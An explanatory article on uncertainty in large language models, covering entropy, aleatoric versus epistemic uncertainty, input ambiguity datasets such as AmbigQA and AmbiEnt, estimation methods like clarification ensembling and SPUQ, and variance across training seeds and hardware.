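# Uncertainty in language models: where it comes from and how it is measured

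## What uncertainty means for a language model

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting how a passage continues, one small piece at a time. Chatbots, search assistants and coding agents run on such models. Their answers tend to read equally fluently whether they are right or wrong, so a reader cannot judge reliability from the tone. Researchers in uncertainty quantification look for ways to compute an uncertainty estimate, a number for a question or an answer that rises as the answer becomes less reliable. A system with a good estimate could use it to decide when to decline to answer, look the matter up, or ask the user what they meant.

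The trouble is that a model can be unsure for quite different reasons. Consider three questions about the English Civil War, the seventeenth-century conflict between Charles I and Parliament:

- Which side in the English Civil War fought for King Charles I?
- Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War.
- Which side fought for the king in that war?

Uncertainty can come from the system, from the range of acceptable outputs, or from the input. The question about King Charles has one right answer, the Royalists (or Cavaliers), so if a model splits its probability between the Royalists and the Parliamentarians, the problem is in what it learned. The request to name one faction has two right answers, and a model that has learned the history well may still split its probability between them. The question about "that war" does not say which war, and historical knowledge cannot supply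 the missing detail.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built 539 triplets of this kind. They began with questions that have a list of right answers, such as one asking for the names of both factions. To make the single-answer version, they picked one answer from the list at random and had OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrite the question until only that answer fitted. GPT-5 then removed a key detail from this version to make it vague, and human annotators checked and often repaired the results. Only the "Name one" wording above comes from their article; the other two are illustrations that follow its procedure. The separation is not perfect, because a model may lack knowledge relevant to any of the questions. For example, a model asked to name one faction may know neither.

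### From token probabilities to an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question and any answer so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. A separate procedure picks a token, the program appends it to the text, and this repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer.

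The probability of a whole answer follows from the product rule. Write x for the question and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the answer y. Then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Suppose the answer consists of the tokens "The", "Royal" and "ists", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.99, each conditional on the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the whole answer a probability of about 0.42, ignoring the end marker. This is the probability of producing these exact words, not the probability that the Royalists are the right answer, because much of the remaining 0.58 may belong to "Royalists" or "the Cavaliers", which are equally acceptable answers.

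Decoding is the procedure that picks the tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Apart from hardware effects, it returns the same answer every time, whether the probabilities of the top two answers were 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.51 and 0.49, so repeating a greedy run doesn't show how close they were. The alternative is to draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, written T, controls how random the draw is by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one.

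Suppose a model has to name one faction and gives the Royalists a probability of 0.8 and the Parliamentarians 0.2, treating each name as a single token for simplicity. At a temperature of 1, it samples with those probabilities. At 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06, and at 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, point out that changing the temperature in effect means using a different language model. This matters for measurement because many uncertainty estimates compare several sampled answers.

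### Entropy and confidence

Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, …, pₖ it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. Two outcomes at 0.5 each have an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two outcomes can have. At 0.9 and 0.1 the entropy is about 0.47 bits, and when one outcome is certain it is zero. The model that favours the Royalists by 0.8 to 0.2 has an entropy of 0.72 bits at a temperature of 1. Its entropy falls to 0.32 bits at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 0.92 bits at a temperature of 2. Changing the temperature doesn't change what the model learned about the English Civil War, so an entropy figure means little unless the temperature is also given.

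The entropy also depends on what counts as one outcome. Suppose a model answers the question about King Charles with "the Royalists" half the time and "the Cavaliers" the other half. The entropy is 1 bit if each wording counts as a separate outcome, but zero if each faction does, because both names refer to the same side.

Entropy describes a whole distribution, whereas confidence is the estimated probability that one particular answer is correct. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty from confidence, though many articles treat them as two ends of one scale. It defines uncertainty as the dispersion of the model's predictions, which has no true value to check against. Confidence concerns correctness, so one can check it by marking the answers.

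A model's entropy can be high when its answers are correct and low when they are wrong. A model that names the Royalists and the Parliamentarians equally often when asked for one faction has an entropy of 1 bit, yet confidence in either answer should be close to 100%. A model that learned the history wrongly may answer the question about King Charles with "the Parliamentarians" 98 times in 100, so its entropy is very low even though the answer is wrong. Wrong answers that a model gives consistently and with high probability are called confident errors, and they are the hardest to detect with estimates based on spread.

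### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians and engineers distinguished epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty long before language models existed. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, since a dictionary can settle its meaning (it means head). Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, since even a perfect model of the coin yields only probabilities.

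Uncertainty about a coin toss is aleatoric, from the Latin for dice. It remains no matter how much the model learns, because the question as posed has more than one possible outcome. Uncertainty about something a dictionary could settle is epistemic. It comes from what the model does not know, and more data or a better model could remove it.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into two kinds. Model uncertainty arises because the class of models the designer chose may not contain the ideal predictor, and approximation uncertainty arises because training on limited data may not find the best model in that class. Neural networks are so flexible that their model uncertainty is often small, but their approximation uncertainty tends to be large, especially where examples are sparse.

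A single probability cannot tell the aleatoric and epistemic parts apart. Compare a coin known to be fair with a coin of unknown bias, where every chance of heads between 0 and 1 seems equally plausible. Call that chance α. For the unknown coin, the probability of heads is the average of α over all the possibilities,

∫₀¹ α dα = 1/2,

which is the same as for the fair coin. The difference appears only when evidence arrives. After one toss that lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss rises to 2/3 for the unknown coin and stays at 1/2 for the fair one. A language model that gives two answers 0.5 each leaves an observer in the same position, and separating the two parts takes something extra, such as several models whose disagreement one can measure.

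The difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters when a system can refuse to answer, wait or gather more information, because only epistemic uncertainty gives it a reason to learn more. If the system must always answer, the difference may not matter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesian statisticians often make this argument.

### Where the boundary runs

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what counts as a way to remove uncertainty. A designer can add training examples, but can also change the model's inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes of objects described by one feature. The classes overlap over part of that feature's range, and an object there could belong to either. More examples don't help, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If a second feature is added that separates the classes completely, the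 aleatoric uncertainty disappears, but the epistemic uncertainty may grow because a model with more features needs more data.

They conclude that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have no absolute meaning. What counts as aleatoric depends on the setting: the inputs, the outputs, the class of models, and the process that generates the data. To illustrate the effect of the class of models, they describe a learner that draws a rectangle around the positive examples in a diagram. If the sides must run parallel to the axes, every rectangle that fits the data also encloses a particular new point, so all of them classify it as positive. If the rectangles can be tilted, some that fit the same data equally well leave the point outside, so the prediction becomes uncertain.

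The Civil War questions work in much the same way. If the input is only the sentence about "that war", the answer stays open however much history the model learns. If the input also includes the earlier conversation, in which the user was asking about Oliver Cromwell, those messages serve as the second feature, and the only remaining uncertainty is about the history. Uncertainty also depends on how the outputs are defined. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two factions has one bit of entropy over faction names and none over the categories "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

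This dependence is a manageable problem in a fixed classification task, because the designer specifies the features and labels once. With a language model, nobody really fixes them. The input can be any text and grows with each message, and the acceptable outputs change from one question to the next.

### Input, system and output

*Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts uncertainty by the stage at which it enters. Input uncertainty comes from ambiguity ("apple" may be a fruit or a company), misspellings, distracting words, and questions unlike anything in the training data. The system adds uncertainty through its architecture and size, inconsistent labels from human annotators, and training settings that lead otherwise similar models to different results. At the output, according to the paper, these mix into a "combined uncertainty" that is hard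 to separate into its sources.

The categories in this scheme also overlap. Hu and colleagues count an unfamiliar question as an input problem, although it causes trouble because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. They also classify sentences with several valid translations under the input, as a property of language. Goloburda and colleagues use narrower categories, and under their definitions several valid translations would clearly count as output variability. The narrower categories are more useful for measurement because each one calls for a different action. A model that lacks knowledge should abstain or consult an outside source. If several answers are right, it can give one of them, and if the question is ambiguous, it should ask for clarification.

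Goloburda and colleagues argue against matching this scheme to the older pair by calling system uncertainty epistemic and the rest aleatoric. First, input ambiguity is reducible, unlike aleatoric uncertainty. A clarifying question can reveal which war the user had in mind, although further training cannot. Second, output variability need not be a defect, since a request to name an animal that lives in the desert has many good answers.

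A defender of the older pair can reply that clarification changes the input, so the ambiguity was aleatoric relative to the original question and stopped being so once the question changed. That is correct by Hüllermeier and Waegeman's own account, but it doesn't much help a system choose its next step, because "aleatoric" covers both the case where it should ask and the case where it should just answer. The disagreement over output variability is partly about terminology. *MAQA* (2024), the dataset by Yongjin Yang, Haneul Yoo and Hwaran Lee that includes the Civil War question, treats questions with several answers as cases of "data uncertainty", another name for the aleatoric kind. Its questions are unambiguous, and the ones that test general knowledge from web searches have 4.5 right answers on average. Nobody disputes that a model may spread its probability over such answers. The dispute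 is over whether the spread is a reason to distrust any one of them, and for correctness it plainly is not. This matters in practice because Goloburda and colleagues found that the common estimates did best when a question had a single right answer and gaps in knowledge were the only source of uncertainty.

Other researchers have dropped or tried to replace the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for language models. Herbold and Lemmerich drop it because the line is often unclear, many applications do not need it, and the underlying probabilities are computed in the same general way for both kinds. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, call it too crude because it does not show which part of the generation process an uncertainty comes from. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023), by Joris Baan and colleagues, instead proposes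 a two-dimensional scheme that includes sources in the production of language, such as the speaker's perspective and choice of words, and sources in the modelling. Some critics want entirely new definitions, particularly for agents that talk with users over many turns. The older terms are still useful for distinguishing whether more learning would help within a stated setting.

Researchers also classify uncertainty in other ways. Ou and colleagues follow the computation from the input through the model's parameters and token probabilities to decoding. Herbold and Lemmerich also include the people or programs that write the request and read the reply. Someone who wants the capital of Scotland may phrase the request in many ways, the model may word its reply in many ways, and whoever reads the reply has to interpret it. Among the surveys that Liang and colleagues review, some group uncertainty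 by the stage of a model's development or use at which it arises, and others group the estimates by method. Liang and colleagues themselves group estimates by where in the computation they are taken: from the updates that the network's components make, from its internal state, from the token probabilities, or from the meanings of finished answers. In their example, a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, answers a mathematics question. The sampled answers agree on a wrong result, so comparing their meanings shows almost no uncertainty, while the internal state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

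## Uncertainty from the input: ambiguity, wording and unfamiliar questions

An input can cause uncertainty in at least four ways. It may be ambiguous or lack a detail, as in "Which side fought for the king in that war?" It may contain noise, such as "Charels" for "Charles" or a pasted paragraph about another war. Its wording may affect the answer even when the meaning stays the same. For example, a model may name the Royalists when the question begins "Which side" and the Parliamentarians when it begins "Who". Or the input may be unlike anything in the training data, such as a question about an Oliver Cromwell letter found last week. Researchers have measured ambiguity and wording much more thoroughly than noise and unfamiliarity.

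### Ambiguity in ordinary questions

Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, took 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and paid crowdworkers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer. When workers found several answers, they rewrote the question for each one, with as few changes as possible, so that only that answer fitted. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers. Even a question that looks clear, such as when the film "Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone" came out, can have two answers, because the London premiere was on 4 November 2001 and the cinema release was on 16 November.

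In a sample of 100 questions, the most common problem was a vague reference to an event (39%). Others left out a property needed to settle the answer (27%), such as whether to count a special episode of a series, or used a name that fits two people or things (23%). A few (3%) combined two questions in one, so the dataset also includes questions that aren't strictly ambiguous. People find the task hard too. When two workers listed answers independently, they agreed only moderately, with an overlap score (F1) of 61 out of 100.

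Many of the ambiguities were visible only to someone who had read about the subject. A classifier given only the question correctly labelled 67% of questions as ambiguous or not, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common label. The accompanying rewrites looked reasonable but often didn't match the facts. One asked where "Snow White and the Huntsman" was filmed in 2017, five years after its release. The distinction behind this result is still in use, though the models are long obsolete. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates ambiguity that is visible from the question alone from ambiguity that takes knowledge to see. For the first kind, a clarifying question tends to be a generic request for more detail. Offering the user a choice between competing readings requires knowing what those readings are.

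*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents AmbiEnt, a dataset of 1,645 examples in which ambiguity comes more from the wording of sentences than from their facts. Each example pairs two sentences and records whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if it means they are married to each other, but leaves it open if it means only that both have spouses. An example counts as ambiguous when different readings lead to different labels, which is the case for 35% of them. Liu and colleagues wrote or collected 142 examples by hand. For the rest, a language model generated candidates, which linguistics students labelled and team members checked.

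Nine crowdworkers then labelled each ambiguous example. Their agreement was slight, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.67 when they labelled versions that spelled out one reading, so most of the disagreement came from the sentences' ambiguity. Models did far worse at finding the readings. Crowdworkers accepted 32% of the disambiguations that GPT-4 wrote, against 90% of the dataset's own. GPT-4 also contradicted itself on 76% of the pairs of readings, agreeing that the sentence might mean either one and also that each was the only possible meaning.

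Asking a model directly whether an input is ambiguous still worked badly in a more recent test. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, had GPT-5.4-mini state its confidence that examples from AmbiEnt were ambiguous. The AUROC, which here is the chance that a random ambiguous example gets a higher score than a random clear one, was 0.51, and guessing would give 0.5. The test used only 150 examples and a small model, and larger models may well do better.

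### Clarifying the question in several ways

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, measure ambiguity indirectly, by resolving it in several ways and checking whether the answer changes. Their procedure has three steps:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification might add that "this country" means the United States.
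2. The model under test answers each clarified version several times. A language model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the share of answers in each group serves as its probability.
3. Averaging the distributions for all the versions gives an overall distribution, whose entropy splits into two parts.

Write x for the question, Y for the answer, c for a clarification and q(c | x) for its weight. Then

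H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + Σ q(c | x) H(Y | x, c).

The sum on the right is the average entropy within the versions. The mutual information, I(Y; C | x), measures how much the answers differ between versions, and Hou and colleagues attribute it to the input. Deep ensembles, which are sets of separately trained models, use the same equation with models in place of clarifications, and disagreement between the models counts as epistemic uncertainty.

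Suppose "that war" could mean either the English Civil War, where the Royalists fought for the king, or the American War of Independence, where the Loyalists did. If both readings have equal weight and the model is certain of its answer under each, the overall distribution is 0.5 for the Royalists and 0.5 for the Loyalists. Its entropy is log 2, or 1 bit. The entropy within each reading is zero, so all of the uncertainty comes from the ambiguous input. The table compares this case with two others that have the same total entropy.

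| Case | First version | Second version | Total | Between versions | Within versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question, model certain of each answer | Royalists 1 | Loyalists 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Ambiguous question, model less certain | Royalists 0.9, Loyalists 0.1 | Royalists 0.1, Loyalists 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Clear question, model ignorant | Royalists 0.5, Parliamentarians 0.5 | Royalists 0.5, Parliamentarians 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

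The total is the entropy of the answers across the clarified versions, which can differ a lot from the entropy of the answers to the original question. A model that always interprets "that war" as the English Civil War will answer the original question with "the Royalists" every time, so the entropy of its answers will be zero. Clarifying the question still reveals the full bit of uncertainty. This is an advantage because, as Goloburda and colleagues found, ambiguity tends to lower the usual uncertainty estimates.

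The method fails when the clarifications leave out a reading. If they mention only the English Civil War, every version of the question yields "the Royalists" and both parts of the entropy are zero, even though the question is still ambiguous. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that such omissions matter a great deal. On 200 questions from AmbigQA, the between-versions term distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.72 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, and 0.90 when they came from the dataset's human annotators. The other estimates they tried scored about 0.55.

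Hou and colleagues got the score of 0.72 by giving GPT-4 the 16 most similar annotated questions as examples. When Lee and colleagues reran the method with three fixed examples and three clarifications per question, it scored 0.61. The two experiments also used different models to answer the questions, so the examples may not explain the whole drop.

Hou and colleagues make two further assumptions. The first is that the entropy within versions measures the model's lack of knowledge, which is correct only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. A request to name one of the two main factions has two right answers even when fully clarified, and the method would count that spread as ignorance. They acknowledge this assumption and make their main claims about the ambiguity term. The second assumption concerns the weights, which reflect how often the clarifying model proposes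 each reading rather than how often users mean it. If nine users in ten mean the English Civil War, the input in the first row of the table contributes 0.47 bits, not 1.

### Which words cause the ambiguity

Lee and colleagues divide the between-versions term among phrases of the question to show the user what to change. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff according to what each player adds. They prompt a language model to pick out ambiguous phrases, then prompt it again to write three readings of each. The model under test answers the question five times for every combination of readings. The value of a set of phrases is how much clarifying them lowers the entropy. A phrase's share is how much it adds to that value, averaged over every possible order of clarifying the phrases.

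In an example from Lee and colleagues, a man in a suit walks into "the bank", and the question is whether he went there to deposit money. Both phrases are ambiguous, since "a man in a suit" may be a customer or a robber, and "the bank" may be a financial institution or a riverbank. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely and the answer is "yes" only for a customer at a financial institution. Then "yes" has a probability of 1/4, and the entropy of the answer is 0.81 bits. Clarifying either phrase first lowers the entropy to 0.5 bits on average, a gain of 0.31 bits, and clarifying the other phrase then gains the remaining 0.5. Each phrase's share is the average of its gains when clarified first and second, about 0.41 bits, and the two shares add up to the total. A simpler rule that counts only the gain from clarifying a phrase second would give each phrase 0.5 bits, for a sum of 1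 bit, which exceeds the total of 0.81.

One weakness is that the language model writes the readings of each phrase separately, so in the example a bank robber on a riverbank gets as much weight as a customer at a financial institution. Lee and colleagues leave filtering such combinations to future work. If the language model picks out a phrase that is already clear, this does little harm, because clarifying the phrase barely changes the answers and its share stays near zero. However, a phrase the model misses gets no share at all. The number of answers needed also grows quickly with the number of phrases. With three readings per phrase and five answers per combination, two phrases require 45 answers and four require 405.

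On AmbiEnt, adding the shares together gave an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for clarification ensembling. The gap was much smaller on AmbigQA, where the new method scored 0.66 against 0.61 with GPT-4, and 0.64 against 0.65 when GPT-5.4-mini answered the questions. The method seems to help most when the ambiguity lies in particular words. It is still unclear whether it helps users. Lee and colleagues had a language model play the user and revise ambiguous questions with the shares as a guide. Its revisions were shorter than those guided by other estimates, but they lowered the entropy by only 0.04 on average.

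### Wording that should not matter

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or rearrange an image while keeping the logic and difficulty the same. Every model answered every prompt six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to estimate ordinary accuracy and the chance of getting a whole family right, meaning four correct answers in a row to each of its four prompts.

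The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but on average they got only 86% of families entirely right, meaning all four tries at each of four related prompts. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5, lower in the ranking, fell from 91.2% to 63.0%. Much of the drop is expected because a single wrong answer among the sixteen fails the whole family. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gets all four tries at a prompt right 93.8% of the time. If its failures on the four prompts were independent, it would get 0.938⁴, or 77%, of families entirely right, and the actual figure was 80.5%. So a model that fails one prompt is only slightly more likely to fail the others in its family, which suggests that failures come more from some detail of the particular prompt than from a missing ability.

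On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs. If a model gives the same wrong answer each time, repeating the prompt reveals no uncertainty, but trying a variant might.

These figures are a poor guide to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. Images accompany 58% of the prompts, and visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers. Some variants are also not strict paraphrases, because their right answer differs from the original's.

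Scoring can make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. If a program accepts only the exact word "Royalists", a prompt that elicits "the king's supporters" lowers the score even though the two answers mean the same thing. This seems to have mattered little in Humanity's First Exam, where a language model graded the answers against a reference. In an audit with a second model, only 3% of the answers marked wrong looked potentially correct or defensible.

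Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, turned sensitivity to wording into an estimate of confidence. Their method collects an answer y₀ to the original prompt x₀ and answers y₁, …, yₖ to altered prompts x₁, …, xₖ. The alterations can be paraphrases, extra punctuation or line breaks, or small changes to the standing instructions, and the method can change the temperature as well. With s for the similarity of two texts, the confidence in y₀ is

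c = Σ s(x₀, xᵢ) s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σ s(x₀, xᵢ),

with both sums running from 1 to k. Weighting by the similarity of the prompts limits the damage from a bad paraphrase.

In one example, GPT-3 wrongly answered "No" to the question "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" and gave that answer a probability of 92%. It answered "Yes" to two of four paraphrases and "No" to the other two, so the confidence fell to 50%. Across five models and four question-answering datasets, the method cut the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by about half compared with the baselines. About five altered prompts gave most of the benefit. However, all five models are now old, and part of the gain came from raising the temperature rather than from paraphrasing.

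SPUQ and clarification ensembling both vary the input, but their designers interpret the resulting disagreement differently. Gao and colleagues, who designed SPUQ, consider it epistemic, as does *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026). Hou and colleagues, who designed clarification ensembling, consider it aleatoric. The first interpretation holds only if paraphrases keep the question's meaning, and the second only if clarifications narrow it. But paraphrases of an ambiguous question often narrow its meaning by accident. Liu and colleagues used this to detect ambiguity in 200 political claims, flagging a claim when a classifier found more than one possible logical relation between it and one of its paraphrases. This caught 89% of the claims that fact-checkers had described as ambiguous, but only 12% of the flagged claims were ones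 they had described that way. For an ambiguous question, a low SPUQ score may therefore reflect the ambiguity more than the model's lack of knowledge. A high score doesn't prove that the model knows the answer either, because it can confidently give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase.

### Noise and unfamiliar questions

The evidence on noise is limited. Hu and colleagues describe misspellings and newly coined words as a problem because they are new to the system, and cite an experiment in which distracting hints in the prompt changed the answers. SPUQ's extra punctuation and line breaks are also mild noise, but Gao and colleagues used them to improve the uncertainty estimate and did not measure how much harm noise does.

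Questions unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution. Hu and colleagues give the example of a search engine that has to judge claims about breaking news. They recommend that a system recognise such inputs and pass them to a person or to a better, more expensive model. It is hard to tell which inputs are out-of-distribution for a language model, because few people outside the developer can check what its training data contained.

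Some unfamiliar questions closely resemble familiar ones. In 8% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. An uncertainty estimate based on how ordinary the text looks would probably be too low for an altered riddle, since nearly all of its words match the original. People make this mistake too. Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that never happened, and three named a real treaty.

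## Uncertainty from the system: data, training runs and hardware

Even when a question is clear, two models with the same architecture, training data and training settings may answer it differently. Developers start training from random numbers and show the model its examples in a random order, so each training run produces a slightly different network. The hardware that runs the finished network can also add small differences.

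### Gaps and errors in the training data

A model can't learn what its training data leaves out. Ou and colleagues give niche technical knowledge and events after training as examples. Data can also become outdated. Hu and colleagues mention programs that label parts of speech, which often learn from older texts and become unreliable on recent ones.

Models trained on the same data tend to share its gaps and errors. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of a model on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. They tested the copies on 9,815 new pairs from the same source. All 100 were right on 6,526 pairs, and all 100 were wrong on 526. Some of those 526 labels are doubtful. In one pair, the second sentence adds "said the report" to a claim about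 empty hospital beds, and the dataset counts it as implied although the first sentence mentions no report. The training labels came from the same process, so they probably contain similar mistakes. Other failures were real, such as failing to distinguish nodding from shaking one's head. Training a 101st copy and comparing its answers with the rest would probably not have exposed these errors.

Where the data doesn't settle the answer, chance can settle it differently in each run.

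### Initial weights and the order of the data

Weights are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. They start at random values, and the training examples are also in random order. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so a developer who changes only the seed gets a new run of the same training procedure.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated the two effects using BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 for analysing text rather than writing it. They fine-tuned BERT, continuing its training on a small dataset for one task. One set of seeds controlled the random initial weights of the final layer, which held only 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters, and another controlled the order of the examples. They ran every combination, 25 by 25 on each of three small datasets and 15 by 15 on a larger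 one, 2,100 runs in all.

On MRPC, a small dataset for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the scores had a standard deviation of 6.1 points. It was 5.8 on average with the initial weights held fixed, and 5.9 with the order of the training data held fixed. The two causes matter about equally, but fixing either one removes very little of the spread, so most of it seems to come from the particular combination of weights and order. On the larger dataset, which has 67,000 training examples to MRPC's 3,700, the standard deviation was only 0.28 points. Failed runs explain part of the difference, since some runs on each small dataset did about as well as always guessing the most common label.

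Models that score almost the same on one test can still have learned different rules. The 100 copies that McCoy and colleagues trained differed only in the final layer's initial weights and the order of the training examples, and all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. The copies were then tested on HANS, which is designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. That shortcut fails when subject and object swap places, because "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best copy did not handle them reliably.

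McCoy and colleagues think that training can end with many different sets of weights that fit the data about equally well. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, reported in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They found that the copies that did relatively well on shortcut-breaking sentences and the copies that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training error with higher error between them.

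### Repeating the pretraining

All of those copies started from the same pretrained BERT. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the pretraining 25 times in *The MultiBERTs*, changing the initial weights and the order of the data, and fine-tuned each model five times per task. On the ordinary MNLI test, two models from the same pretraining run agreed on 93.6% of examples, and two from different runs agreed on 90.1%. On the HANS examples that break the shortcuts, agreement was 88.3% within a run and 81.9% between runs.

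Sellam and colleagues also measured gender bias with sentences about 60 occupations. For each model, they calculated the correlation between its tendency to link an occupation with men or women and American employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across pretraining seeds, while accuracy on the same sentences stayed at about 62.6% (±1.2 points). A test of only one model could therefore have found almost no bias or a strong bias, depending on the seed.

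*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the pretraining of models that, unlike the older BERT, generate text as current models do. It used ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly stable from seed to seed, but individual answers varied. On multiple-choice science questions, agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. With four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer on 62.5% of questions.

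In two of the 50 runs, both at the largest model size, training error spiked and accuracy dropped. Statistics of these runs' weights departed from the normal pattern well before their scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues could not predict the final score reliably until at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps were complete.

These models are tiny by present standards, and stronger models can disagree on fewer easy questions. If two models each answer 95% of a test correctly, they must agree on at least 90% of it. The bound is weaker for hard questions, where accuracy is lower. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters from different seeds in 2024, but the checkpoints are not public, according to Van der Wal and colleagues. How much two runs of a leading model would differ is still largely unknown.

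### Settings, stopping point and size

Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses, such as how far each training step moves the weights. Sellam and colleagues found that no single group of settings matched the original BERT's performance on every task. After one million steps, their models matched it on SQuAD, a reading test, but scored lower on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. After two million steps, they matched it on GLUE and were clearly better on SQuAD. The extra million steps raised accuracy on MNLI from 83.7% to 84.4%, a small but statistically clear gain, and made no measurable difference on MRPC.

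The stopping point matters in fine-tuning too. Dodge and colleagues compared evaluating a model once, at the end of training, with evaluating it ten times per pass through the data and keeping the best version. Evaluating more often gave higher scores and less variation between runs.

The effect of model size depends on what one measures. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC. The standard deviation of the test score was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Part of this spread comes from the particular questions in the test set. On an unlimited test set, the estimated standard deviation falls to 0.21 points for the smaller model but only to 2.08 for the larger. The larger model's runs therefore differed in quality, while most of the variation between the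 smaller model's runs came from the limited number of test questions.

That instability arises in fine-tuning on a few thousand examples and is not a general effect of model size. Ou and colleagues found that, among more recent models, larger ones get lower uncertainty estimates. However, a lower estimate does not show that fewer answers are wrong or that a second training run would produce the same answers.

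### Compression and rounding

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. A common 16-bit format called BF16 takes half the memory of the 32-bit format FP32 but is much less precise, storing 1.00012 as 1. Compression shifts the model's probabilities slightly, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is more likely. But the stored weights stay the same after compression, so compression alone does not make answers vary from one request to the next.

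Rounding during the computation can make the results vary, because the rounded total depends on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1012. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1004 back to 1000 each time and ends with 1000. If it first adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1000 and 8, and rounds their sum to 1010.

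Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much this matters. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. Each model answered the same questions on 12 hardware setups, covering two types of graphics processor (GPU), two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across the setups of 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The competition has 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points.

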